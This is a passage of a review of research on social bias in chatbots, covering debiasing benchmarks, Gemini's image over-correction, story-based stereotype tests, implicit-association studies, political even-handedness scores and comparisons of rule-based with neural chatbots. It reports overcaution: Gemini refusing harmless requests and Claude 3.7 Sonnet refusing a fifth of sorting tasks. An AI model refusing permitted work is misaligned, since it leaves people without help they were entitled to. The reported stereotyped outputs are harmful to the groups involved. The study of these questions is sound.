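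These methods are difficult to compare because researchers test them on different models with different measures. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) tests four prompting methods and four training methods on the same multiple-choice questions and open multi-turn conversations. It scores written replies rather than probabilities, and also examines whether training against some types of bias reduces other types. Its Bias-Free Score counts anti-stereotypical answers as good, along with fair and safe ones. That is reasonable for questions built around a stereotype, but a method that simply reversed stereotypes might also score well.

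### Over-correction

The best-known case of over-correction involved images generated by Google's Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after introducing it. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August, at first for paying users.

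The correction was designed for requests such as a picture of a doctor, which leave gender and race open and make variety a sensible default. It also affected requests for a soldier in a particular army in a particular year, where the army and year mostly determine the soldier's gender and race.

The same thing happened in text when Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that all workers defied the stereotype. Its accuracy on stereotyped sentences fell from 98.4% to 80.5%, so it gave the wrong answer in almost a fifth of them even though the grammar made the right one clear. The correlation with its original biases became −0.62. The model still used gender as a clue to occupation, but partly in the opposite direction.

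Whether OLMo's preference-trained version is also over-corrected depends on the distribution it is compared with. If users ask for an imaginary scientist, making 81% of them women is a skew relative to equal shares, about as large as the base model's skew towards men. But it doesn't make any answer factually wrong, so the harm differs in kind from Gemini's. Testing for over-correction therefore requires both prompts that leave the group open and prompts where the facts determine it, because Gemini would have scored well on the open prompts alone.

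### Whether bias must be addressed during pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues say only that it may benefit from them, and Sivakumar and colleagues call fairer pretrained models the most direct solution. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against studying only finished models. They say a science of AI should explain how training produces a behaviour, so that developers can predict problems from early signs, intervene when a run goes wrong, and eventually design training that avoids these problems. Their argument is mainly about how to understand models, so it could be correct even if fixes applied afterwards worked well.

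A correction learned in post-training may cover only situations like those in the tuning data, and the underlying associations can reappear when someone uses the model for another task. Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes may also weaken the correction, just as fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

But the evidence for acting only in pretraining is weaker than these conclusions suggest. A bias that comes from pretraining is not necessarily easiest to remove there. These studies used general post-training meant to produce helpful assistants, so its failure to remove stereotypes is weak evidence that training aimed at stereotypes would also fail. Post-training also substantially raised women's share in OLMo's answers, apparently without anyone intending it. By contrast, for most of the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared, the differences in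 bias scores could be due to chance, and the recipe with the clearest benefit discarded 97% of the text.

Post-training looks like a better stage than pretraining for changing the default characters in a chatbot's stories. It takes few enough resources that developers can repeat it, counting the results and adjusting each time. But a change in the stories is little evidence that a model will be less biased when it ranks job applicants or serves as the basis for other people's products. Neither pretraining nor post-training yet offers a dependable remedy for bias in those uses.

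Measuring bias early might make it more practical to intervene in pretraining. Most of the rise in OLMo 2 1B's stereotype score came in the first 7% of pretraining, so a developer could test a new corpus at that point and abandon it without paying for the full run. This would work only for large differences between corpora. The rankings of the Pythia seeds shifted during training, which suggests that a small early advantage could disappear by the end.

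## How biased present-day chatbots are when tested

Most of the experiments described so far used small or old models, not the chatbots people use every day. In 2025 and 2026, these chatbots answered direct questions about stereotypes almost perfectly, but they still relied on stereotypes when writing stories or matching names with words.

### Direct questions

The best models now get nearly every question in BBQ right. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and describes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as also at the test's ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still includes BBQ. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model's results on bias and several other safety tests as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5's.

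Scores this close to 100% can't rank the leading models or show whether a new one is less biased than the last. BBQ also rewards caution, because a model that always chose "not enough information" would lose marks only on the companion questions.

Direct questions about stereotypes are probably an even easier test for chatbots to pass. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tested models including ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and found minimal stereotyping on direct questions but a good deal on indirect tests.

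### Stories about invented people

A chatbot has to invent details to write a story, whereas it can decline to guess who forgot a password. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI testing company Giskard, therefore used stories to look for stereotypes that nobody had specified in advance. Each prompt sets one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and a scene, such as a job interview, and the model has to make up the rest.

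With 79 attribute values and 36 scenes, this gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated into each of ten languages. In reply, 23 models from ten providers wrote about 650,000 stories of around 200 words. Three language models then recorded each main character's age, gender, job and 16 other attributes. To find out which attributes went together, the researchers calculated

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

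Here a is the attribute in the prompt and b is one the model added. If 5% of a model's main characters work in finance but 15% of its Jewish main characters do (invented figures), the lift is 3. The researchers kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that were statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

The researchers found 1,580 such associations. Most were harmless, such as linking being old with being retired. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated how far each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. About 15% met that standard. Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones.

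| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the models added | Models with this association (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 |
| Jewish | Works in finance | 12 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 |

These figures count distinct associations, so they don't measure how often a user would see one. The lift is relative to the model's own average, so it can show that a model portrays Jewish characters differently from others, but not whether the difference is larger than in the corpus or the real world.

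The threshold also misses some associations, because a share above 50% cannot double. If 55% of a model's main characters were women, no occupation could have a lift of 2 for women, since 110% of its workers would have to be women. The method is therefore better at finding links between a group and something uncommon, such as a particular profession, than at finding the general shifts towards men or women that Thaler and colleagues measured in OLMo.

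Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that ranked higher in a public comparison of chatbots had slightly more harmful associations. Adding a sentence to the prompt that forbade stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but adding one that asked for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The language of the prompt also mattered. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education, while they linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A developer who tested only in English would miss many of these associations.

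Removing one bias from stories can leave a different one. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) collected 23,800 pieces of writing about animal characters from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the characters, 57% were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and only 2% were female, so about 95% of the gendered characters were male. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias and so have "basically erased female animal characters." A test that only checked whether a story assumed a gender would have counted most of these characters as successes.

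When ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, according to Stanford University (2025). Penn State describes a comparison between real people and chatbots playing people like them. The chatbots used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minorities. When playing a 50-year-old African American woman, a chatbot wrote about gospel music, tough love and natural hair care.

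### Indirect associations

Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to look for associations that people don't report in surveys. Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with words about careers, and women's names share the other with words about family. A second round reverses the pairings. People who are slower in the second round presumably associate men more strongly with careers.

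Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this for chatbots. They gave a model names such as Julia and Ben, had it match them with words such as "home" and "work", and counted the stereotyped pairings. They also had the model choose between two candidates, because research on people suggests that comparing candidates reveals implicit bias better than assessing each one alone. They found widespread stereotypes in eight models that developers had trained to avoid bias.

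In the matching task, nothing about Julia or Ben makes either of them fit "home", so a stereotype is the most obvious clue available. A biased match therefore shows that the model has learned the association, but the association might not affect decisions made with better evidence. Some evidence suggests that it does. Bai and colleagues found that models' associations correlated with their biased decisions, and Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models.

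Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found a closer equivalent to reaction time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps measures how much computation the model used. The prompt told the model to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and gave it a name to sort. In one example, a model used 64 tokens to put "Steve" under career and 192 to put him under family.

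The researchers repeated this with ten pairs of categories and five models. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the strongest pattern, using on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction went against a common association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same tendency in most tests, though the differences were smaller for DeepSeek-R1.

All five models also needed more tokens to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. So the extra tokens seem to come from working against any familiar association, including stereotypes. They don't show unequal treatment by themselves, because a model that puts Steve under family after 192 tokens has still followed its instructions.

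Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on gender and race, using more tokens for the stereotyped pairings. It also refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of its refusals were for stereotyped pairings. o3-mini refused only 6% of requests, but 85% of its refusals were for pairings that contradicted the stereotype. Lee and Lai think Anthropic's and OpenAI's alignment training had opposite effects. If so, part of what the test measures comes from post-training.

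It is unclear whether reasoning reduces such bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found significantly less bias across fifteen stereotype topics with reasoning turned on, but only in some classes of model. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in their ten models. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the model, since the average change in bias across models that improve and models that don't may not differ clearly from zero.

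### Replies to different users

A chatbot can also treat its users differently. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used wording more common among women, such as "maybe", "don't you think?", "lovely" and "our team", while the other was more direct. They then compared the replies of GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama.

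Prompts that used wording associated with women generally led to plainer text at a lower school grade level, especially in emails and job applications, and GPT-4's replies were also less formal. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports that an AI judge comparing the replies mostly chose those to the more direct prompts as more authoritative and competent. Plainer text isn't necessarily worse, though, since many people would prefer a simpler email.

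The models may simply have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the prompt's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the replies' complexity, and usually much less. But even a weak tendency to copy could make the replies to the two versions differ by 0.4 standard deviations, since the choice of version would then explain only about 4% of the variation. Their politeness result is better evidence, because the two sets of prompts differed enormously in politeness but the replies did not. This suggests that the models at least don't copy every aspect of a user's tone.

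Adding an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name did not significantly change any measure of complexity. OpenAI's own study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), found that changing the user's name sometimes changed ChatGPT's reply, but fewer than 1% of those differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

The user's gender has affected answers more when it could seem relevant to the advice. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which five models advised women to ask for less pay than men with identical qualifications. In another study, four models gave feedback on 600 essays by middle school students, first without information about the writer and then with details such as race and gender. Girls received more praise and less constructive criticism than boys, according to WIA Report's *Study Finds AI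 Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism*. Fox News reports the same tendency for students described as Black, Hispanic or Asian, so these students, like the girls, got less help with their writing.

Users also differ in dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models up to GPT-4 judged speakers of African American English more harshly, for example by matching them with less prestigious jobs, even when the prompt didn't mention race. Those models are now old, so we can't safely assume either that current chatbots do the same or that post-training has solved the problem. The study of women's wording also used old or small models.

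### Political even-handedness

Developers have their own tests of political slant and define neutrality differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as giving opposing views "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The test sends a model pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. According to AiNews, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

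eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. For the other four models, the article also gives the percentage of replies that acknowledged opposing views.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing views acknowledged | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 3–5% |
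| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3–5% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A model can be even-handed and still write one-sided text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4 but scored far higher on even-handedness, because its replies to the two sides were more alike. Even-handedness also differs from accuracy, since on some questions one side has much better evidence.

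OpenAI published a broader definition a month earlier. It counts a single reply as biased if, for example, the chatbot presents a political opinion as its own or intensifies the user's slant. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any political bias. That total includes replies about recipes and computer code, so the percentage is a poor measure of how the chatbot handles political questions.

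Anthropic had a reason to want a good result. As Fortune (2025) points out, it published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". In October 2026, the company announced even-handedness scores of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports finding no information on how many pairs were tested, who graded them or the margin of error. The site, which describes itself as machine-run, then tested two of the models on 36 prompt pairs of its own. A judge from another company rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them.

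That is consistent with Anthropic's claim but can't confirm it. A model that passes 34 of 36 could have a true pass rate from about 82% to 98%, and one that passes all 36 could have a true rate of 90%. The questions also differed from Anthropic's, and pairs of prompts in a single language would miss the more pro-government answers that chatbots give in some other languages.

### Why the tests disagree

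A model could score 99.7% on BBQ and still produce dozens of harmful associations in stories, because BBQ rewards it for not guessing, while writing a story requires it to invent details that the prompt leaves out. BBQ also scores each answer separately, whereas a skew may be visible only across hundreds of stories.

How a study treats refusals can change its result. Lee and Lai excluded them, partly because refusals are much longer than ordinary replies and would have inflated the token counts. When they put o3-mini's refusals back in, its racial bias in one test rose from 0.64 to 0.82 standard deviations. In a test of agreement with stereotypes, a refusal would instead count as a sign of fairness.

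Automated judges also introduce errors. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Anthropic's usual grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Their ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to grade other Claude models, and a judge may give higher ratings to replies that resemble its own.

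Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the same associations as the human panel, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about age, income, education, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. The average gaps were at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale. But education and income were also among the attributes with the largest number of harmful associations in the stories, so a developer who relied on a model to check stories for bias would tend to miss the most common kinds. Nearly 90% of the panel were white and all of them lived in the UK, so the human ratings are not a neutral standard.

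Public tests may also become less useful as models train on text that contains them. The word lists for the IAT come from well-known psychology papers, and BBQ has been online for years. In Lee and Lai's experiment, "IAT" appeared in 16% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, though the researchers found that this recognition did not explain its unusual results. A model can recognise a test without having memorised its answers, and developers can also raise a score legitimately by training models not to guess. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these has happened. New stories are less vulnerable because they have no answer key to memorise.

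### What can be traced to pretraining text

Outsiders can't trace any of these findings to particular pretraining text, because the companies don't release their pretraining data. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Fable 5.1's training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models.

The indirect evidence is strongest for associations that many models share. A quarter of the harmful associations in *StereoTales* appeared in at least half of the models, and Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models inherited them from similar pretraining data and alignment methods. But models can resemble one another for other reasons, including training on text that other models wrote. Differences between languages also fit the mixed-corpus formula's predictions. The ten associations that Lee and Lai tested are linked somewhat more firmly to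 text, because earlier researchers had found them in word representations computed from large corpora. Those findings show that ordinary text contains the associations, but not that o3-mini learned them in pretraining.

Other results seem to come from post-training. Web pages and books seem unlikely to have taught models to make so few animals female, or to have led o3-mini and Claude to refuse opposite halves of the same test. Valerio Capraro and colleagues, whose research PsyPost describes, suspected that human feedback had made models especially inclined to include women in traditionally male settings and to protect women from harm. The even-handedness scores also partly reflect deliberate training, since Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed.

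A fully open model such as OLMo 3 would allow a more direct test. Le Jeune and colleagues have released their code and stories, so researchers could adapt the prompts, run them after each stage of OLMo 3's training, and look for the same associations in its corpus. If a link between Jewish characters and finance were already present in the corpus and the base model, pretraining would be the likely source. If the link appeared only after fine-tuning or preference training, researchers could search those much smaller datasets instead.

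## How generative chatbots compare with rule-based ones

Rule-based chatbots have no pretraining corpus, so any bias in their replies must come from somewhere else. Xue and colleagues rate that bias as "low", but they base the rating on an argument about programmers' control over the replies, not on a measurement. Several studies between 2018 and 2023 tested rule-based chatbots alongside ones that had learned from data, and the rule-based ones did no better on some tests.

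### How a rule makes a reply

ELIZA is simple enough to follow by hand. It reads its rules from a separate file called a script. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Joseph Weizenbaum built it as a tool for studying how people and machines converse, not as a chatbot.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the procedure with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you", and tries the patterns that the script lists under that word. One of them is

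(0 YOU 0 ME)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the pattern divides the sentence into four parts:

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

The script pairs this pattern with the reply

WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU

The program replaces the 3 in its reply template with the third part of the user's sentence and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence has several keywords, the program uses the highest-ranked one. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains that the script also needs some replies for a "null template", which applies when nothing else matches. These replies would fit almost anything.

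The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so the rule works just as well with other words. If a user types "You think immigrants are lazier than me", the same rule produces "What makes you think I think immigrants are lazier than you". The rule doesn't mention immigrants, and a programmer checking it for bias would find nothing wrong with it.

Later chatbots used the same idea on a larger scale. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace created in 1995, has more than 20,000 rules, according to *The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). Its rules are written in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), and each one pairs a pattern with a template for the reply. Kuki, the rule-based chatbot in the more recent tests, also runs largely on AIML. It has won the Loebner Prize, a contest for the most human-like chatbot, five times.

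### Bias without a corpus

Some of the bias in a rule-based chatbot comes from the people who write its rules. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, accept that rules can encode "the biases of the rule-makers", but they consider the problem worse in systems that learn from data.

Early voice assistants, for example, used machine learning to recognise speech, but their makers apparently wrote many of the replies in advance. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) describes how a reporter sexually harassed Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home to test their responses. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, occasionally replied graciously or flirtatiously, and rarely objected. Most of them had female-sounding names and voices. A 2019 UNESCO report, quoted by the New Statesman (2021), said that such assistants "reflect,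 reinforce and spread gender bias". The report recommended more diverse development teams and an end to making assistants female by default.

Gaps in the rules can also cause bias. Suppose a script has rules for "my husband" and "my wife" but none for "my partner". Some users will get a relevant question about their family, while others will be told "Please go on". Dialect could have the same effect. A hypothetical pattern (0 HE IS 0) would match "He is driving" but not "He be driving", so speakers of African American Language would be told "Please go on" more often. This is allocation bias, and a test that only looks for offensive replies can't detect it.

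A rule-based chatbot can also repeat or accept the user's own bias. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types that men are all alike, and ELIZA asks in what way. The program would presumably have asked the same question if the user had said this about women or Muslims. It treats the groups equally but doesn't challenge the stereotype about any of them.

### Replies to sexual harassment

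In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) extended the harassment test to more systems. They based 35 prompts on sexually explicit messages that users had sent to a chatbot, and collected 689 replies. Besides the four voice assistants, they tested four rule-based chatbots (including ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E.) and four systems that had learned from conversations.

The rule-based chatbots were the most likely to refuse, change the subject or tell the user off. However, A.L.I.C.E. often played along or flirted in response to sexual comments. The systems trained on data were mostly incoherent and sometimes flirted or returned insults.

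To find out whether cleaner data would help, Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a generative chatbot on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages filtered for profanity. It still gave replies that seemed flirtatious, and they concluded that biased data was not the cause. That conclusion goes too far, because a profanity filter removes swearing but doesn't add examples of people refusing harassment, so the model had little to learn a refusal from. When a user professed to love porn, for instance, the model replied "Please tell me more about that!" ELIZA might print the same kind of remark when it finds no keyword.

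*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) collected 2,441 chatbot replies to abuse and had 472 people rate how acceptable they would be in a workplace. Polite refusals scored highest, while flirting and retaliation scored lowest.

| System | Type | Average rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alley | Rule-based | 0.452 |
| Siri | Voice assistant | 0.431 |
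| A.L.I.C.E. | Rule-based | 0.425 |
| Cleverbot | Learned from data | 0.414 |
| ELIZA | Rule-based | 0.405 |
| NeuralConvo | Learned from data | 0.401 |
| Model trained on filtered Reddit messages | Learned from data | 0.379 |
| Retrieval system | Learned from data | 0.355 |

The researchers report that most of the systems that learned from data did worse than the others, but they found no statistically significant difference between Cleverbot, NeuralConvo, ELIZA, A.L.I.C.E. and Siri. They also removed the incoherent replies before the raters saw them, which probably helped the systems that learned from data.

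Alley, a chatbot for language learners, refused politely 31% of the time, which probably explains its lead. ELIZA is also rule-based but scored about the same as NeuralConvo. So the particular replies written for Alley seem to have mattered more than the use of rules.

### What early models learned from online conversations

Many generative chatbots of that period were trained on social media conversations. Henderson and colleagues used automatic classifiers to estimate how much hate speech and offensive language there was in several dialogue datasets. They then trained two models on the Twitter dataset and applied the same classifiers to the models' replies. The last two rows of the table are for one of these models.

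| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support for Ubuntu | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Reddit discussions of politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Model's replies, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| Model's replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |

With random sampling, the replies contained about as much hate speech as the training text, as the mathematics of pretraining would suggest. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, removed nearly all of it. The most probable replies are presumably bland ones that fit many conversations. The other model also wrote much less hate speech with beam search. (The classifier initially counted technical advice about "killing" a computer process as hate speech, which the researchers had to correct.)

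Tay is the best-known failure of a chatbot that learned from social media. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Many of them sent it racist messages, and it began posting racist messages of its own to other users. Microsoft shut it down within a day. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot, can also repeat a slur, but only to the user who typed it, because every user starts with the same script.

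Gontier and colleagues combined generative and rule-based designs for a chatbot contest in 2017. Their system included models trained on roughly 1 million conversations from Twitter and 4 million from Reddit, and they warned that these models were "rife with biases and hate speech". Partly for that reason, they added the rules from A.L.I.C.E., assuming that hand-written rules are safer. Another network chose between the replies that the components proposed.

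### Kuki compared with neural models

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on that assumption. It compares Kuki with Microsoft's DialoGPT, GPT-2 and two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot. Each system replied to four kinds of input, with 180 inputs of each kind. Three automatic tools checked the replies: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier, and Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged as unsafe.

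| Input | Kuki | BlenderBot, small | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 6.11% | 1.11% | 2.78% | 8.89% | 12.78% |
| Tweets | 9.44% | 16.67% | 15.00% | 13.33% | 11.11% |
| Abusive messages | 26.67% | 18.89% | 28.33% | 44.44% | 40.56% |
| Attempts to provoke a chatbot | 9.44% | 19.44% | 23.33% | 19.44% | 36.11% |

Kuki gave the fewest flagged replies when people tried to provoke the chatbots, with 17 out of 180. The next-best systems had 35, and GPT-2 had 65. But in friendly chat, Kuki had 11 flagged replies, while the small BlenderBot had two. With abusive messages, Kuki's rate nearly tripled.

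Kuki's habit of repeating users' messages may explain part of that rise. Dinan and colleagues noticed that when all three tools flagged one of its replies, the reply had often repeated some or all of the user's message. The attempts at provocation tended to be offensive in subtler ways, so repeating them would be flagged less often. However, all three tools agreed on only four of Kuki's 48 flagged replies to abusive messages, so the observation covers very few cases.

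The tools rarely agreed about any of the systems. The safety classifier looks for anything unsuitable to say to someone you have just met online, and it flagged BlenderBot for preferring whiskey to wine. It also flagged Kuki for responding to a joke about cotton candy with a complaint about humans who blame others. Dinan and colleagues tried the tools on 500 messages that already had labels, and the percentages they report imply these counts:

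| Tool | Unsafe messages flagged (of 217) | Safe messages flagged (of 283) |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15 | 1 |
| Safety classifier | 107 | 45 |
| Perspective | 75 | 16 |

The classifier missed half of the unsafe messages and flagged 16% of the safe ones. Kuki's total was below 16% in three of the four settings. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary conversation, but a difference of a few points between two chatbots still means little.

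In a second test, the researchers gave the chatbots demeaning statements about groups. They combined 17 groups with ten negative adjectives and worded each combination in three ways, such as "Women are foolish", "Women are usually foolish" and "I think women are foolish", which gave 510 statements. They then checked whether each reply had a positive tone, whether it lacked a negation such as "not", and whether a second classifier labelled it offensive in the context of the conversation.

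| Chatbot | Positive tone | No negation | Offensive in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 43.14% | 1.57% | 22.35% |
| BlenderBot, large | 62.75% | 6.27% | 24.71% |
| DialoGPT | 76.08% | 4.31% | 71.96% |
| Kuki | 60.98% | 86.67% | 75.49% |
| GPT-2 | 57.65% | 15.49% | 88.63% |

By the last measure, Kuki did much worse than either BlenderBot model and about as badly as DialoGPT. A chatbot can fail this test without writing anything offensive of its own, by repeating the statement or answering "I agree". Dinan and colleagues called this problem the "ELIZA effect" and used "Tay effect" for the problem of chatbots that introduce offensive content.

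The three measures often contradict one another. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the statement, but the word "don't" made them look like disagreement. BlenderBot often began with "I don't think", which could lead to real disagreement or to a remark that the user's opinion was unpopular. Three of the researchers also classified 75 replies by hand. They mostly agreed on which ones accepted the statement, but decided that whether a reply did so was a poor test of its quality. A chatbot that claims not to understand a slur hasn't accepted it, but hasn't responded well either.

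These results support a "low" rating for only part of the problem. When provoked, Kuki produced fewer flagged replies than the neural models, but it responded poorly to prejudice from users.

### Direct questions about groups

*BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested social bias more directly, using a program that combines groups with characteristics to make questions. To look for openly expressed bias, the program names two groups and asks whether one is smarter than the other, which one is smart, or why one is smarter. An answer counts as biased if the chatbot agrees, chooses a group or offers a reason. The program also asks about one group at a time and calculates how often the chatbot answers favourably for each. The variance of these rates, multiplied by 100, measures how differently the chatbot treats the groups.

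| Chatbot | Openly expressed bias | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.03% | 0.32 |
| DialoGPT | 22.71% | 6.97 |
| Kuki | 21.78% | 0.16 |
| BlenderBot | 18.41% | 0.92 |
| Cleverbot | 7.2% | 1.08 |
| ChatGPT | 2.72% | 0.85 |

Kuki expressed bias almost as often as GPT-3, but its rate of bias varied less between groups than that of any of the other nine systems in the study. Based on the square root of the variance, the rate for a group typically differed from the system's average by about 4 percentage points for Kuki, 9 for ChatGPT and 26 for DialoGPT.

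Rules that ignore which group the user names could explain both of Kuki's results. For example, a rule might answer "Of course" to any question beginning "Do you agree that". If BiasAsker asked whether old people are smarter than young people, and then the reverse, the chatbot would agree both times. Both answers would count as biased, although the chatbot favoured neither group. This is a guess, because Wan and colleagues did not examine Kuki's rules, but it also fits Kuki's poor responses to demeaning statements.

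ChatGPT, by contrast, usually declined to compare groups, presumably because of its post-training. It still treated some groups differently. For example, it agreed that short people are smart, explaining that they have to use their brains more to compensate for their height, but did not agree that tall people are smart. The groups it favoured most, such as old people and transgender people, tended to be ones the other chatbots favoured less.

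ChatGPT had no interface for automatic testing, so the researchers typed in its questions by hand and asked far fewer than they asked Kuki. To test for openly expressed bias, they asked ChatGPT 780 questions about 13 pairs of groups and Kuki 18,396 questions about 73 pairs. To measure variation between groups, they asked ChatGPT 60 questions per group and Kuki 336. With 60 questions per group, a chatbot that had a 10% chance of answering favourably for every group would still get a variation score of about 0.1 by chance. That is more than half of Kuki's score, so some of the gap between the two chatbots is probably noise.

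Three of the overall rates in the paper appear to be wrong. It gives 32.82% for Vivo's assistant Jovi, 32.05% for Oppo's Breeno and 26.03% for Xiaomi's XiaoAi. Each figure is higher than that assistant's rate for any single category, such as age or religion, which is impossible for an average. Weighting the categories by their number of group pairs reproduces the published rates for Kuki, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but gives about 17% for Jovi, 17% for Breeno and 13% for XiaoAi. The paper's headline result, that up to 32.83% of questions trigger biased behaviour, is the Jovi figure and shouldn't be relied on.

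### What each design can and can't do

These scores are out of date, because they describe systems from 2023 or earlier and today's leading chatbots answer direct questions about stereotypes almost perfectly. None of the comparisons discussed here is more recent, and none covers health advice or customer service, where an organisation might have to choose between the two designs. But both designs still work as they did then, which has some lasting consequences.

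A rule-based chatbot can express bias only on subjects that its rules cover or its users bring up. If it can't write stories, for example, it can't make every doctor in them a man. It may also give irrelevant replies. When a user asked Gontier and colleagues' system for more information about an article, the rule-based chatbot A.L.I.C.E. proposed a reply about "how much fun it is talking with you". A low bias score may therefore just mean that a chatbot does very little. This doesn't matter for a program that only books appointments, but it makes the score a poor basis for comparing that program with a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

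Rule-based chatbots are much more consistent than generative ones. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running ELIZA's original code with a corrected version of the 1966 script. The program reproduced the conversation that Weizenbaum published, except in two places. In Dinan and colleagues' test, Kuki's replies to the three wordings of a demeaning statement all had the same tone, positive or not, in 93% of cases, compared with 29% for the small BlenderBot. If the three replies had been unrelated, the figures would have been about 29% for Kuki and 26% for BlenderBot. So changing a word or two altered BlenderBot's tone about as much as starting a new conversation would have. A bad rule gives a bad answer every time, but that also means a tester can find it with one question.

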